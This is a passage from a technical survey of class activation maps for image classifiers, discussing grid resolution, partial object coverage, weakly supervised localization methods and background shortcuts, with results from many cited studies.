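Activation can appear next to the feature that caused it. A bright cell over the ripples may be caused by the duck beside them, and a bright cell over the duck's tail may be caused partly by the ripples. The second case is a more serious problem when inferring from the map that the classifier used the object, because the map seems to show that it used the duck.

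### Whether cells stay aligned with the image

These averages don't show what a particular cell responds to in a particular photograph. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) investigated this by changing an image in small steps to push the activations of one cell in a 7×7 feature map towards zero. The cell was most sensitive to the pixels that changed most. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet-101 depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background.

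In the shallowest of three face-recognition networks, the cells mostly depended on the areas beneath them, but in the two deeper ones, cells in the top row drew on the centre of the face. Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarged maps are unreliable for deep networks. Their evidence for misplaced cells is a set of example images, with no measure of how often or how far cells shift, so it shows that alignment can fail but not that it usually does.

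*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) tests a related kind of map. The networks it examines recognize birds by comparing cells with learned examples of parts, then enlarge the grid of similarities to show where a part was found. The researchers drew a box around the brightest area and altered only the pixels outside it to weaken the match. In one example, the peak activation fell by 75%. In others, the bright area moved. They suggest that networks based on VGG-16 did better because their receptive fields are narrower. Because the changes were chosen to weaken the match, the test shows that a cell's surroundings can affect its activation but doesn't measure how much an ordinary background contributes.

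Older evidence also suggests that cells preserve information about position. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) describes an experiment that rebuilt photographs by replacing each 16×16-pixel patch with patches from other images whose features were most similar. The replacements matched the centres of the receptive fields reasonably well, even though the fields were much larger. This agrees with the bell curve, in which the pixels at the centre matter most. A bright cell therefore shows roughly where its cause is, but not reliably which side of the duck's outline the cause is on.

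Padding makes the correspondence between grid cells and image patches less exact. Most networks add a border of zeros around their grids so that filters can be applied at the edges. *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) points out that without padding, each cell corresponds exactly to one patch of the image. But in its example, a 224-pixel image gives a 4×4 grid in which each cell depends on a patch 200 pixels wide, so every patch covers about 80% of the image.

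*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes enlarging maps by spreading each cell's value over the image as a bell curve that represents the receptive field, instead of interpolating between neighbouring cells. The aim is to show which pixels a cell stands for, not to add detail. This should show the uncertainty more accurately, though the method still uses the same average shape for every cell.

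### Objects smaller than a few cells

Small objects should be the hardest to locate on a coarse grid. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate the number of cells an object occupies by multiplying its share of the image by the number of cells in the grid. A square 40 pixels on a side covers 3.2% of a 224×224-pixel image, which is about 1.6 cells on a 7×7 grid and 6.3 on a 14×14 grid.

They argue that an object needs to cover about four cells, two in each direction, for the map's peak to fall on it reliably. After bilinear enlargement, the peak lies at the centre of a cell, so a smaller object can lie between the centres. But a square one cell wide always contains a centre, so this geometry alone requires only one cell. The figure of four rests more on their measurements on Pascal VOC, where adding a finer layer improved all three of their localization measures only for objects below roughly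 3.3 to 4.5 cells.

The paper's clearest results come from 859 brain scans with tumour masks. The classifier was 97.9% accurate and had a final grid of 8×8 cells. The last four columns show how often the map's peak fell inside the tumour. SVD-Fusion CAM, the paper's own method, weights cells by the strongest spatial patterns in the gradients. The two-layer version averages an 8×8 map with a 30×30 map from an earlier layer.

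| Tumour | Cells occupied on average | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pituitary | 0.90 | 1.3% | 5.7% | 7.3% | 27.7% |
| Glioma | 2.47 | 9.4% | 12.2% | 14.6% | 23.6% |
| Meningioma | 2.98 | 46.9% | 55.7% | 53.4% | 75.1% |

Pituitary tumours cover 1.41% of the image on average, so Grad-CAM's peak landed on them about as often as a randomly chosen pixel would. Yet the network recognized these tumours almost perfectly, so a peak that misses a small object is weak evidence that the classifier ignored it.

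Tumor size doesn't fully explain the misses, since gliomas occupy nearly as many grid cells as meningiomas but were much harder to locate. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may recognize gliomas partly by swelling and displaced tissue outside the mask. If so, some of the peaks counted as misses were on tissue the network used.

### What finer maps cost as evidence

Zhou's group removed some of the downsampling, which gives a finer grid whose cells still add up to the class score. But the modified network needs retraining, so its map can't show why a classifier already in use gave a particular answer.

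Drawing the map from an earlier layer can give a 56×56 grid without changing the classifier. But earlier layers mostly respond to edges and textures, and Domeniconi and colleagues describe the maps drawn from them as noisy and less specific to the class. Grad-CAM's averaging fault can also occur at these layers, even in networks that end in global average pooling.

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Refinement of Low-level Feature Based Activation Map*, deal with the noise by training a second network to turn early features into a map. One penalty pushes uncertain pixels towards 0 or 1, another keeps the bright area small, and random erasing encourages the map to include more of the object. The map's clean outline comes partly from these training goals, so it isn't reliable evidence of what an ordinary classifier used.

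Combining layers is the most common approach in recent work. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes several such methods, including *Poly-CAM* (2022), which repeatedly combines enlarged maps from late layers with finer activations from earlier ones. The late layers are meant to identify the relevant area, and the earlier ones to add detail.

In the brain scans, the benefit of adding the finer layer depended on how the layers were weighted. Adding it raised SVD-Fusion CAM's overall hit rate from 25.8% to 43.3%, but lowered the hit rate of a method with a single weight per channel from 20.5% to 18.7%. The two-layer map also did worse in a deletion test on 180 scans, where the area under the class-score curve rose from 0.453 to 0.510 (lower is better). The researchers attribute this to the removal of scattered pixels, which disrupts the image less than removing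 one solid area. They may be right, but there is no clear evidence that the map was more faithful, even though it was much better at locating tumours. The researchers had also used tumour masks from other scans to choose the layers and their weights.

RefineCAM, a method by Domeniconi and colleagues, enlarges the map from each chosen layer to the size of the image, then multiplies the maps pixel by pixel instead of averaging them. Only areas that are bright in every layer stay bright, so an area that one layer misses entirely can't be recovered. The researchers scored the results on 1,000 ImageNet images with a measure that combines a pixel-removal test, the stability of the map and a preference for small bright areas. RefineCAM raised Grad-CAM++'s score from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet-18 but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer-based network.

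Both scores for each network start from the shallowest layer, so the gain on ResNet-18 is relative to a noisy early map rather than the usual last-layer map. Multiplying values between 0 and 1 also tends to shrink the bright area, which by itself improves the score.

Another option is to enlarge the features before computing the map. *FeatUp* (2024) does this with a trained upsampler that takes a vision transformer's features from 14×14 to 224×224. The finer features can give more precise maps, but the classifier made its original decision without them.

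Zhang and Günther's method avoids the grid when applied to a class score. It changes the image's pixels to alter the score, then blurs a map of those changes. On 5,000 ImageNet images, at a threshold of 0.5, its maps had a mean IoU with the objects' boxes of 29.1%, compared with 23.4% for Grad-CAM. Removing the top 10% of pixels also reduced the classifier's performance more than with Grad-CAM, although Grad-CAM did slightly better at 50%. The map shows where small, coordinated changes affect the score most, which isn't necessarily where the existing evidence is.

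Guided Grad-CAM gets its detail by multiplying the coarse map by a map of pixel gradients from Guided Backpropagation. If the coarse map is bright over the duck's head, the product can show the outline of the bill and the eye. But Guided Backpropagation failed the randomization test, so a sharp outline of the bill may show only that the photograph has strong edges there. The extra detail also barely improved the match with occlusion maps.

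## Why the maps favour the most discriminative part

The map often leaves out a bird's wings and tail. Its coarse grid blurs the bird's outline but doesn't explain this omission, since the wings and tail can cover many cells. Either the classifier didn't use them, or it did and the map doesn't show it. The heatmap looks the same in both cases, but the classifier could have used the whole bird only in the second.

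### How often a map stops at a part

Papers on weakly supervised localization usually name partial coverage as CAM's main fault. *TS-CAM* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2021) measures how common it is, as a percentage of all images. The paper takes the images that a network classified correctly but boxed with an IoU below 0.5, and sorts those boxes by type. It first sets aside boxes that overlap several annotated objects. Of the rest, it counts a box as partial if more than half of it lies inside the true box, and otherwise as too large if it covers more than 70% of the true box.

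| Network and dataset | Partial | Too large | Several objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 3.85 | 9.58 | 10.65 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 3.22 | 9.49 | 10.36 |
| VGG-16, CUB | 21.91 | 10.53 | – |
| Inception v3, CUB | 23.09 | 5.52 | – |

Partial boxes were the rarest of the three failures on ImageNet but the most common on the bird photographs of CUB, where they affected more than a fifth of all images. The balance among the failures depends on the threshold, because a lower one enlarges every box, but both networks show the same contrast between the datasets. An explanation of partial coverage should therefore also account for why it is so much worse for bird species than for everyday objects.

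### One part can satisfy the loss

The usual training loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Its gradient with respect to that class's score is p − 1. At the start of training on 200 bird species, p is about 0.005, so the gradient is close to −1 and the loss is about 5.3. Once p reaches 0.99, the gradient is −0.01 and the loss is 0.01. If the network gets there using only the bird's head, learning to use the wings as well can reduce the loss for that image by at most another 0.01.

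Training still encourages the network to use the wings in photographs where the head is hidden or turned away, because p is lower there. Using them reduces the loss only slightly when the head is in plain view.

Average pooling doesn't change this much, because a broad response raises the mean, but so can a strong response in a few cells. On a 14×14 grid, ten cells at 19.6 and 186 cells at 0 have the same mean as 196 cells at 1. A threshold of 20% of the maximum marks about 5% of the image in the first map and all of it in the second.

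The gradient on each cell of the correct class's map is (p − 1)/196, whether the cell lies on the head, a wing or the water. The push towards a broad response is therefore no stronger on the object than on the background.

The map probably highlights the head rather than a wing because softmax depends only on differences between class scores. If plain brown feathers raise the scores of all 200 species equally, they don't help to tell the species apart. As explained earlier, training tends to keep each channel's average weight across classes near zero. A channel that responds to any bird's plumage will therefore have weights near zero for most species, and plumage will be dim on their maps. On ImageNet, the same channel helps to separate birds from canoes and bookcases, so it can have a positive weight for every kind of bird.

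This would explain why partial boxes are so common on CUB. In *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Bae, Noh and Kim (2020) report that their corrections to CAM helped more on CUB than on ImageNet. They offer a similar explanation, that the birds share features such as feathers and wings, so the regions that distinguish them are smaller. The evidence is indirect because the datasets also differ in size and in how cluttered the pictures are. A direct test would be to train the same network twice on the same photographs, once with species labels and once with broader ones, and compare the maps.

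### Channel weights, cancellation and the threshold

Bae, Noh and Kim argue that the channels often contain the whole object and that CAM loses part of it in three ways.

Class activation maps can favour the most discriminative part of an object because channels that respond to smaller areas can get larger weights. In an example from the paper that proposed thresholded average pooling, one channel responds to a bird's head and another to its body, with similar peaks of about 65 and 59. The head covers fewer cells, so its channel averages 2.5 across the grid, compared with 9.9 for the body. Training compensates by giving the head a weight of 0.04 and the body 0.01, so each channel adds about 0.1 to the class score. The map applies these weights to the activations in each cell, so the head peaks at about 65 × 0.04 = 2.6 and the body at only 59 × 0.01 = 0.6. Thresholded average pooling reduces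 this imbalance by averaging each channel only over cells above a set fraction of its maximum, but it requires retraining the network.

Channels with negative weights are a second reason the maps favour the most discriminative part. Many of these channels respond inside the object. For example, a channel that responds to cats' bodies may also respond to a dog's body, which looks similar, and have a negative weight for "dog". It then lowers the "dog" map's values over part of the dog. When Bae and colleagues drew separate maps from the positive and negative channels, both sets overlapped the objects' bounding boxes to almost the same degree. They therefore set negative weights to zero when drawing the map.

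The third reason is that the threshold is set as a fraction of the map's maximum. Suppose a head covers five cells with the value 10 and a body covers 40 cells with the value 1.5, on a grid of 196 cells that are otherwise 0. A threshold of 20% of the maximum is 2, which keeps only the head. Bae and colleagues instead use 35% of the 90th percentile, which is 1.5 here, so the threshold is about 0.5 and the body is kept too.

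The table shows how often each version of VGG-16 produced a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 when given the correct class.

| Change to CAM | Classifier | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 53.68% | 59.65% |
| Negative weights set to zero | Original | 64.30% | 60.44% |
| Percentile threshold | Original | 65.90% | 62.08% |
| Both of these | Original | 76.42% | 62.77% |
| Thresholded pooling | Retrained | 64.10% | 62.38% |
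| All three | Retrained | 80.72% | 62.68% |

The fourth row is the most informative because it uses the same classifier as the first. Using the same channels and weights differently improved the result on CUB by nearly 23 points, so a map confined to the head doesn't show that the network failed to respond to the rest of the bird. The same two changes added only about three points on ImageNet, as expected if partial boxes are a small share of the failures there.

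*Beyond Softmax* (2025) also reports that setting negative weights to zero generally improved localization on ImageNet, for both CAM and Grad-CAM, in networks with an added branch that scores each class separately. But when the picture contains a second object, this change can let that object onto the map. In the earlier example of a duck beside a goose, the goose stayed off the duck's map only because its neck counted against "duck". Bae and colleagues likewise found that in ImageNet pictures with several objects, channels with negative weights tend to respond to objects of other classes.

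Lowering the threshold has limits too. *CREAM* (2022) points out that the less distinctive parts of an object and the background can have indistinguishable values on a CAM. The background can even score higher. Zhu, She and colleagues (2021), in *Background-aware Classification Activation Map for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, show a woodpecker whose tail scores lower than the tree trunk behind it, so any threshold low enough to include the tail also includes the trunk.

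### Strong activation in the wrong direction

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap between Classification and Localization for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, look at the same problem one cell at a time. The values of all channels at cell u form a vector F_u, and the class has a weight vector w_c. The map's value at the cell is their dot product, which splits into three factors:

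M_c(u) = ‖w_c‖ · ‖F_u‖ · cos(w_c, F_u).

The map's value at a cell is the length of the class weight vector, times the length of the cell's feature vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. The first factor is the same for every cell. The second measures how strongly the network responds at the cell, and the third measures how well the direction of that response matches the class weights. Suppose the weights are (1, 0), the head's features are (5, 0) and the wing's features are (1.4, 4.8). Both feature vectors have length 5, so the network responds equally strongly to the head and the wing. But the cosines are 1 and 0.28, so the map's value is 5 at the head and 1.4 at the wing.

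Kim, Kim and colleagues show examples from VGG-16 in which wings and bodies are bright on a map of ‖F_u‖ alone but dim on the CAM. Across the CUB test images, the cosines inside the birds' boxes cluster at small positive values and don't clearly separate the bird from the background in the box. The researchers' explanation is that training aligns only the average feature vector with the class weights and doesn't require the vectors in individual cells to align.

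The formula is an identity, so it can't by itself show that the low cosine is a fault. For a classifier with these weights, a wing cell with a cosine of 0.28 adds less to the class score than a head cell whose feature vector has the same length, so the map correctly shows the wing cell as dimmer. The decomposition also shows that the network does respond to the wing, which the CAM alone would not show.

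### Testing whether convolution is to blame

Gao and colleagues attribute partial coverage to convolution. They argue that each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so a convolutional network breaks an object into local pieces and can classify it from a few of them. They expected a vision transformer to do better. It cuts the image into a grid of patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every block of layers, self-attention updates each token with information from all the others. An additional class token collects information from the patches, and the network uses this token to classify the image.

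TS-CAM multiplies two maps. The first is an attention map, which is the same for every class. It averages over all blocks the weight that the class token gives each patch. The second is a class map computed from the final patch tokens, much as CAM computes one from channels. The table gives the percentage of acceptable boxes when the correct class is known.

| Map | Network | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
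| CAM | VGG-16 | 58.0 | 59.0 |
| Attention map alone | DeiT-S, a transformer | 73.0 | 54.7 |
| Class map alone | DeiT-S | 18.3 | 46.0 |
| Both multiplied (TS-CAM) | DeiT-S | 87.8 | 67.6 |

The product covers birds far better than CAM does, and the share of CUB images with partial boxes fell to 6.3%. However, the two separate rows don't support the explanation from locality. If long-range connections were enough for a class map to cover the whole object, the transformer's class map should beat CAM's, but it does much worse on both datasets. Gao and colleagues found that the patch tokens had become so similar that the class map could hardly separate the object from the background.

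Much of the wide coverage therefore comes from the attention map, which contains no information about the class. Like Eigen-CAM, that map can outline a bird very well without showing why the network chose one species over another. On ImageNet, TS-CAM produced partial boxes for 3.78% of images, about the same as the two convolutional networks, so its better score there must come from avoiding other failures.

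Yasuki and Taki (2024), in *CAM Back Again*, tested the role of locality more directly by drawing plain CAMs from convolutional networks with large filters. ConvNeXt has 7×7 filters, RepLKNet has filters up to 31×31, and SLaK's can exceed 51×51. ConvNeXt and RepLKNet tended to mark whole birds, while SLaK tended to mark only parts of them. This suggests that a wider view of the image is not enough to produce wider maps.

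The effective receptive field, the area of the image that noticeably influences a cell, didn't explain the results either. Networks with larger fields scored higher overall, but within the RepLKNet family the best-scoring networks tended to have smaller ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that CAMs from ResNet-50 are often partial even though its theoretical receptive field is wider than its input image.

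The best RepLKNet reached 90.99% on CUB with plain CAM, while Yasuki and Taki list 73.2% for CAM on a ResNet. They attribute the difference to the features. In RepLKNet and ConvNeXt, the strongest pattern across the channels accounts for more than half of the feature map and covers the whole bird. Used alone, without class weights and so without regard to the bird's species, this pattern from RepLKNet gave the most complete map in their experiments. It scored 93.6%, although they didn't choose its threshold on separate images.

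Architecture alone, however, doesn't explain why maps cover only part of an object. Six versions of RepLKNet, fine-tuned on the birds without extra data augmentation, scored from 55.6% to 85.3%, and pre-training on larger datasets tended to lower the score. On ImageNet, maps from the positive channels of ConvNeXt, RepLKNet and SLaK scored only 61.0%, 60.1% and 55.5%. Partial coverage is evidently not inherent to convolution, but it is still unclear which features of a network's design and training cause it.

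### A bad box can be a good explanation

How these causes matter depends on what the map is for. A map used to locate a duck should cover the whole bird, while a map used to describe the classifier should cover whatever raised the "duck" score, even if that is only the head. The same map can do both when the classifier uses the whole bird evenly. When the classifier relies mostly on the head, an accurate map of what it used covers too little of the duck to give a good bounding box. A method that spreads the map over the wings improves the box but describes the classifier less accurately.

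Some researchers state openly whether they aim to explain a classifier's decision or to locate the object. In *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) contrast their work with methods that explain decisions and say that theirs is meant to mark as much of the object as possible. Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) draw the same distinction in *Region-CAM*, noting that methods designed to show faithfully what drove a prediction may highlight the background or other objects, and so suit localization less well.

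A partial map doesn't necessarily show all the evidence the classifier used, however. In the example from Bae and colleagues, the head and the body contributed equally to the score, though the body's peak brightness was less than a quarter of the head's. The map is correct, since a small area has to be brighter to contribute as much as a large one. But with a threshold of 30% of the maximum, the box would contain only the head and leave out the body. The total brightness of each region is therefore a better guide to what the classifier used than the area above a threshold.

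### Training the classifier to use more of the object

One response to partial coverage is to hide the most distinctive part during training, so that the network has to learn others. Hide-and-Seek covers random patches of each training image. When a patch happens to cover the duck's head, the label is still "duck", so a network that had relied on the head alone can reduce its loss only by using something else.

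ACoL and ADL use the network's own activations to choose what to hide. ACoL has two classifiers that share the same features. It erases the region the first classifier relies on most from the feature map, and the second has to recognize the object from what is left. This is meant to make the two classifiers find complementary parts. ADL does something similar with one classifier and a single pass, by dropping the most active area of the feature map in randomly chosen training steps.

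CutMix replaces a patch of one image with a patch of another and divides the label between the two classes in proportion to their areas. If a patch from a canoe photograph covers the duck's head and fills 30% of the picture, the label becomes 70% "duck" and 30% "canoe". The network has to recognize both from incomplete views, without losing part of the image to a blank patch. SPG leaves the image intact. It uses the attention of deeper layers to make a rough mask of foreground and background, then trains shallower layers to match it.

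Bae and colleagues tested two of these methods on VGG-16. Hide-and-Seek produced acceptable boxes for 71.57% of the birds and ADL for 73.96%, compared with 53.68% for plain CAM. On ImageNet, neither improved much on CAM's 59.65%, with Hide-and-Seek at 61.23% and ADL at 59.24%. Hide-and-Seek also lowered classification accuracy, from 69.95% to 66.10% on the birds and from 65.39% to 62.28% on ImageNet. Choe and colleagues found that none of the five methods did much better than CAM under equal conditions.

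Hiding parts of the object can also teach the network to rely on the background, because rewarding it for finding more evidence doesn't ensure that the evidence belongs to the object. If a patch covers the whole duck, only the lake remains, but the label is still "duck". Yang, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combinational Class Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, say that erasing methods often highlight background that is common to a class, and Zhu, She and colleagues make the same criticism.

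Kim, Kim and colleagues retrain the network to correct the misaligned features. After a few rounds of ordinary training, they treat the cells with the strongest response as the object and those with the weakest as background. One penalty then turns the object features towards the class weights and the background features away from them. Another strengthens the response where features already point in the same direction as the class weights. They also randomly drop the strongest activations in an earlier layer and penalise any resulting change in the final feature map, which spreads the response more evenly.

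With all three penalties, the share of acceptable boxes on CUB rose from 60.74% to 93.17%. The first penalty alone gave 76.10%, and the third alone 75.06%. The new maps covered wings, legs and tails that were missing from the original maps. The boxes were still far from exact, scoring 47.8% at a stricter IoU of 0.7, compared with 21.2% for plain CAM. On ImageNet, the score at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 62.0% to 69.2%.

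The procedure assumes that strong activation marks the object. This suits photographs of single birds, but if the network responds strongly to the lake in a picture, the first penalty would turn the lake's features towards "duck". For CUB, the researchers also used the fact that every class is a bird in training. They let the second penalty treat a cell as part of the bird if its features matched the weights of other species.

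If retraining widens a map, the new classifier may well use more of the bird, and its map may be accurate. But that map is evidence only about the new classifier. It can't show that the old one used the wings, and the need for retraining suggests that the old one gave them little weight. It also doesn't show that the new classifier's decision depends on the wings. If a network has learned to recognize a duck from either the head or the wings, its map will highlight both when both are visible, although covering either one might leave its answer unchanged.

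### Redrawing the map of a trained classifier

Other methods leave the classifier as it is and change how they read its features. Yang, Kim and colleagues rank the classes from most to least likely, then add the maps of likely classes and subtract those of unlikely ones. In one version, the most likely class gets a weight of 1, the least likely gets −1, and the weights in between follow a quadratic curve. Adding the same grid to every class's map doesn't change the softmax output, and because these weights add up to zero, it doesn't change the combined map either.

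Yang, Kim and colleagues found that the maps of the least likely classes tend to highlight the background, and subtracting them makes the object stand out. Finer-CAM does the opposite and subtracts the maps of similar classes. Subtracting "goose" from "duck" leaves only the details that distinguish the two birds, while subtracting "bookcase" would leave everything that distinguishes a duck from a bookcase, which could include most of the bird. Both maps can describe the same classifier correctly, because the discriminative part of an object depends on which other classes the network has to distinguish it from.

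It is hard to tell how much this combination improves localization by itself. The full method reached a top-1 localization accuracy of 52.4% on CUB and 50.2% on ImageNet, but it also adds trainable layers that connect distant parts of the image.

Ordinary CAM applies the same class weights at every position, although the network learned those weights from averaged features. BagCAMs, a method by Zhu, Chen and colleagues, instead starts from a rough map and computes, for every pair of cells, how the rough score at one would change with the features at the other. It then adds up these effects to get each cell's final value. Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested BagCAMs on a trained ResNet-50 without retraining it. With the correct class given, the share of acceptable boxes rose from 66.06% to 87.44% on CUB and from 67.30% to 70.78% on ImageNet.

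Some of this improvement comes from the choice of layer. Zhu, Chen and colleagues drew their BagCAMs maps from the third stage of the network and the CAMs from the fourth. They also report a score for pixel masks on CUB that doesn't depend on a threshold. At the fourth stage, CAM scored 65.94 and BagCAMs scored 72.98. Moving to the third stage raised BagCAMs to 84.38 and Grad-CAM++ from 71.49 to 76.33.

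The reason for the rest of the improvement is less clear. In the final formula for BagCAMs, the sum over the other cells is a factor with the same value everywhere on the map. The rest of the formula multiplies each cell's activation by its own gradient, which is HiResCAM. If the factor is positive, the two maps should therefore be identical after rescaling. Yet a method with HiResCAM's formula scored only 72.96 in the third stage. The published software may compute something other than the formula, or the two methods may take their gradients from different outputs. The results are good evidence that an unchanged classifier's features can locate whole birds, but until this discrepancy is resolved, they are weak evidence for the paper's explanation of how.

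Region-CAM goes further from the classifier's own weighting. On VGG-16, it works as follows:

1. For four of the network's stages, add up the positive gradients of the class score at each position. The activations play no part in this step.
2. Combine the four resulting maps into one.
3. Sort the positions in each stage into groups with similar features. Cai and Abhayaratne found that ten groups worked best in their segmentation tests.
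4. Replace each value on the combined map by the average of its group, starting with the deepest stage and ending with the shallowest.

Region-CAM's top-1 localization accuracy on ImageNet was 51.7%, compared with 47.2% for LayerCAM and 43.6% for Grad-CAM. Without the averaging in step 4, Region-CAM scored 43.1%, so its lead over LayerCAM depends entirely on that step. The averaging mattered less in a segmentation test on Pascal VOC with another network, where the mean IoU was 46.5% for CAM, 54.1% for the combined gradients, and 60.1% for the averaged map.

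Cai and Abhayaratne average the values within each group because they assume that positions in the same group have the same meaning and should therefore have the same value. This is reasonable for objects, since the feathers on a duck's wing and back belong to the same bird, but it is a poor assumption about a classifier, which may rely on one patch of feathers and ignore another that looks similar. The averaged map gives both patches the same brightness. Grad-CAM's averaging across cells unintentionally has the same kind of effect.

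To show that their maps also mark what the network needs for classification, Cai and Abhayaratne covered the parts of each image where the map exceeded 85% of its maximum. Top-1 accuracy fell from 70.0% to 57.2% with Region-CAM, 62.5% with Grad-CAM and 68.5% with LayerCAM. But the test doesn't control for how much of the image is covered. Region-CAM gives whole groups of pixels the same value, so it probably covers more of the image than LayerCAM, whose high values are scattered points. Covering more of an image usually lowers accuracy more, whichever part is covered.

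Wider maps from an unchanged classifier show that its features separate the object from its surroundings well enough to outline it, so a network trained on labels alone can register more than heads. They don't show that the class score drew on everything inside the outline. Showing that would require a map whose values correspond to contributions to the score, or an experiment that covers up equal areas.

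### Borrowing the outline from another model

Other methods add a second model, and the simplest of these train it on the first model's output. PSOL, as Zhu, She and colleagues describe it, uses an existing weakly supervised method to draw rough boxes on the training images, then trains a separate network to predict boxes as if the rough ones were correct. The second network can smooth out errors that vary from image to image, but it draws boxes based on what it learned from thousands of examples, without using the classifier.

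More recent methods use large models trained on other data. CLIP is trained on a very large set of captioned images and scores how well a text matches an image. Its score for "a photo of a duck" can replace the class score in Grad-CAM, which works with any differentiable output. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines objects without naming them, usually starting from a point or a box. A program can therefore pass a map's brightest point to SAM and get a sharp outline of whatever is there.

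Cai and Abhayaratne describe segmentation methods that use SAM or CLIP. In 2024, Xiaobo Yang and Xiaojin Gong used SAM to refine the results of weakly supervised segmentation. In 2025, Lianghui Zhu's group used CLIP to refine maps from the original CAM, in a method called WeakCLIP. Cai and Abhayaratne object to using SAM in work described as relying on image-level labels alone, because SAM was trained on more than a billion masks on 11 million images. CLIP was trained without masks, but its training captions can contain much more information than a one-word label.

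This objection matters little to someone who only wants outlines of ducks, and a model like SAM may be the most practical choice for that. But the outline is very weak evidence about the original classifier. SAM can outline a whole duck from a point on its head because it has learned where objects end, and it would do the same if the classifier had responded only to the bill. If the brightest point lay on the lake, SAM could return an equally clean outline of the water. The classifier supplies only the position of that point, which the map already showed.

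## Whether the map shows the object or its surroundings

A class activation map can leave out a duck's wings and include things that aren't part of the duck. If a classifier has learned to use the lake as a cue, an accurate map will be bright over the lake. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut because it often appears with the label in the training data but isn't part of the object.

### Why labels may not pick out the duck

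Choe and colleagues argue that image-level labels sometimes don't provide enough information to locate the object in a picture, even with an ideal classifier. They treat each image as a collection of small patches. Every patch shows one cue, such as a duck's head, webbed feet or water, and has the same label as its image. The score of a cue is p(duck | cue), the probability that a patch showing it comes from an image labelled "duck". A localization method marks a patch as part of the object if its cue's score reaches a threshold.

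Their lemma states that some threshold marks exactly the object's patches if and only if

p(duck | object cue) / p(duck | background cue) ≥ 1

for every pairing of an object cue with a background cue. If every object cue scores above every background cue, a threshold between the two groups separates them. If one background cue scores above one object cue, any threshold low enough to include the object cue also includes the background cue. No threshold can separate two cues with equal scores either, but the lemma avoids that case by assuming that scores vary continuously.

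Suppose a dataset contains these patches:

| Cue | Patches from duck images | Patches from other images | Probability of "duck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 30 | 5 | 30/35 = 0.86 |
| Webbed feet | 2 | 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Water, after adding 40 patches from images without ducks | 30 | 45 | 30/75 = 0.40 |

With the original data, a threshold of 0.67 or below marks the water along with the feet, and a higher one leaves out the feet. The scores are correct, since water is better evidence for the label in this dataset. Adding 40 water patches from images without ducks lowers the score for water to 0.40, and any threshold between 0.40 and 0.67 then marks the feet but not the water. Eleven extra patches would have been enough to make such a threshold possible. Adding duck photographs that show more of the feet would also work, since six more patches of feet would raise their score to 8/9, or 0.89.

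Choe and colleagues link the problem to duck photographs containing more water than feet. But in the last row of the table, a threshold exists even though water still outnumbers feet by 15 to 1 in the duck images. In their formula, the score for feet divided by the score for water equals the ratio of feet to water in duck images divided by the same ratio in all images. The ratio in duck images is 2/30 throughout, but adding water to the other images lowers the overall ratio from 3/35 to 3/75. The result therefore rises from 0.78 to 1.67, above the 1 that the lemma requires.

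### What the argument assumes

Real classifiers only estimate the probabilities, while the lemma assumes they are known perfectly, so more data or a better network can't solve the problem if the new data have the same proportions. But the lemma covers only methods that score patches by these probabilities. A method that also used the fact that feet are attached to bodies could mark the duck correctly, although it would have to get that fact from somewhere other than the labels.

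The argument is also based on separate patches, but a cell in a real network responds to a large part of the image. A cell over the feet can respond to the duck's body above them, which should raise its score, since feet under a duck's body nearly always come from a duck image. The score of a cell over water next to the body should rise for the same reason. A wider view tends to bring both scores close to 1, so it doesn't help to separate them.

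Training on whole images can produce a better map than the lemma suggests. CAM's training fits the average of all the cells to the image's label rather than fitting each patch's probability separately. If every duck image shows a duck's head and no other image does, the network can get every label right from the head alone and give water a weight of zero, even though p(duck | water) is 0.86. But the labels don't require this solution, and the network may also use the water. Zhu, She and colleagues add that training sets for localization contain no images of pure background, so the classifier never has to give all the classes low scores at once.

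### Trains on rails and boats on water

Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, looked for background in the CAMs of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they grouped the features of every region above 20% of the map's maximum into two to four clusters. They displayed each cluster as heatmaps on about a dozen training images, and a person marked it as the object or a "distractor", such as the tracks under a train. The whole process took less than six hours.

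In 182 classes, at least one cluster was a distractor. In the others, the clusters typically corresponded to different parts of the object. The true number may be higher than 182, because most classes had only two clusters and a less common background cue could share a cluster with the object. Still, the result suggests that in most classes the main evidence on the map belonged to the object.

Kolesnikov and Lampert then removed the cells that matched a distractor, without retraining the network. The share of images with an acceptable box rose from 42% to 80% for speedboats and from 32% to 60% for snowmobiles. The average gain over the 182 classes was only 4.9 points, so the background usually affected the boxes much less than in these two classes. For a few classes the boxes got worse. A box around a whole person often overlaps a bath towel enough to count as acceptable, so including the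 person can raise a map's score.

Other researchers changed the training data. Kamalzare, Kahani and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of scene context on weakly supervised semantic segmentation*, proposed a system that recommends scenes to add, such as railway tracks without trains for the class "train". *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that such images have to be collected deliberately. If the training data already contained many tracks without trains, tracks wouldn't be such a good cue for trains.

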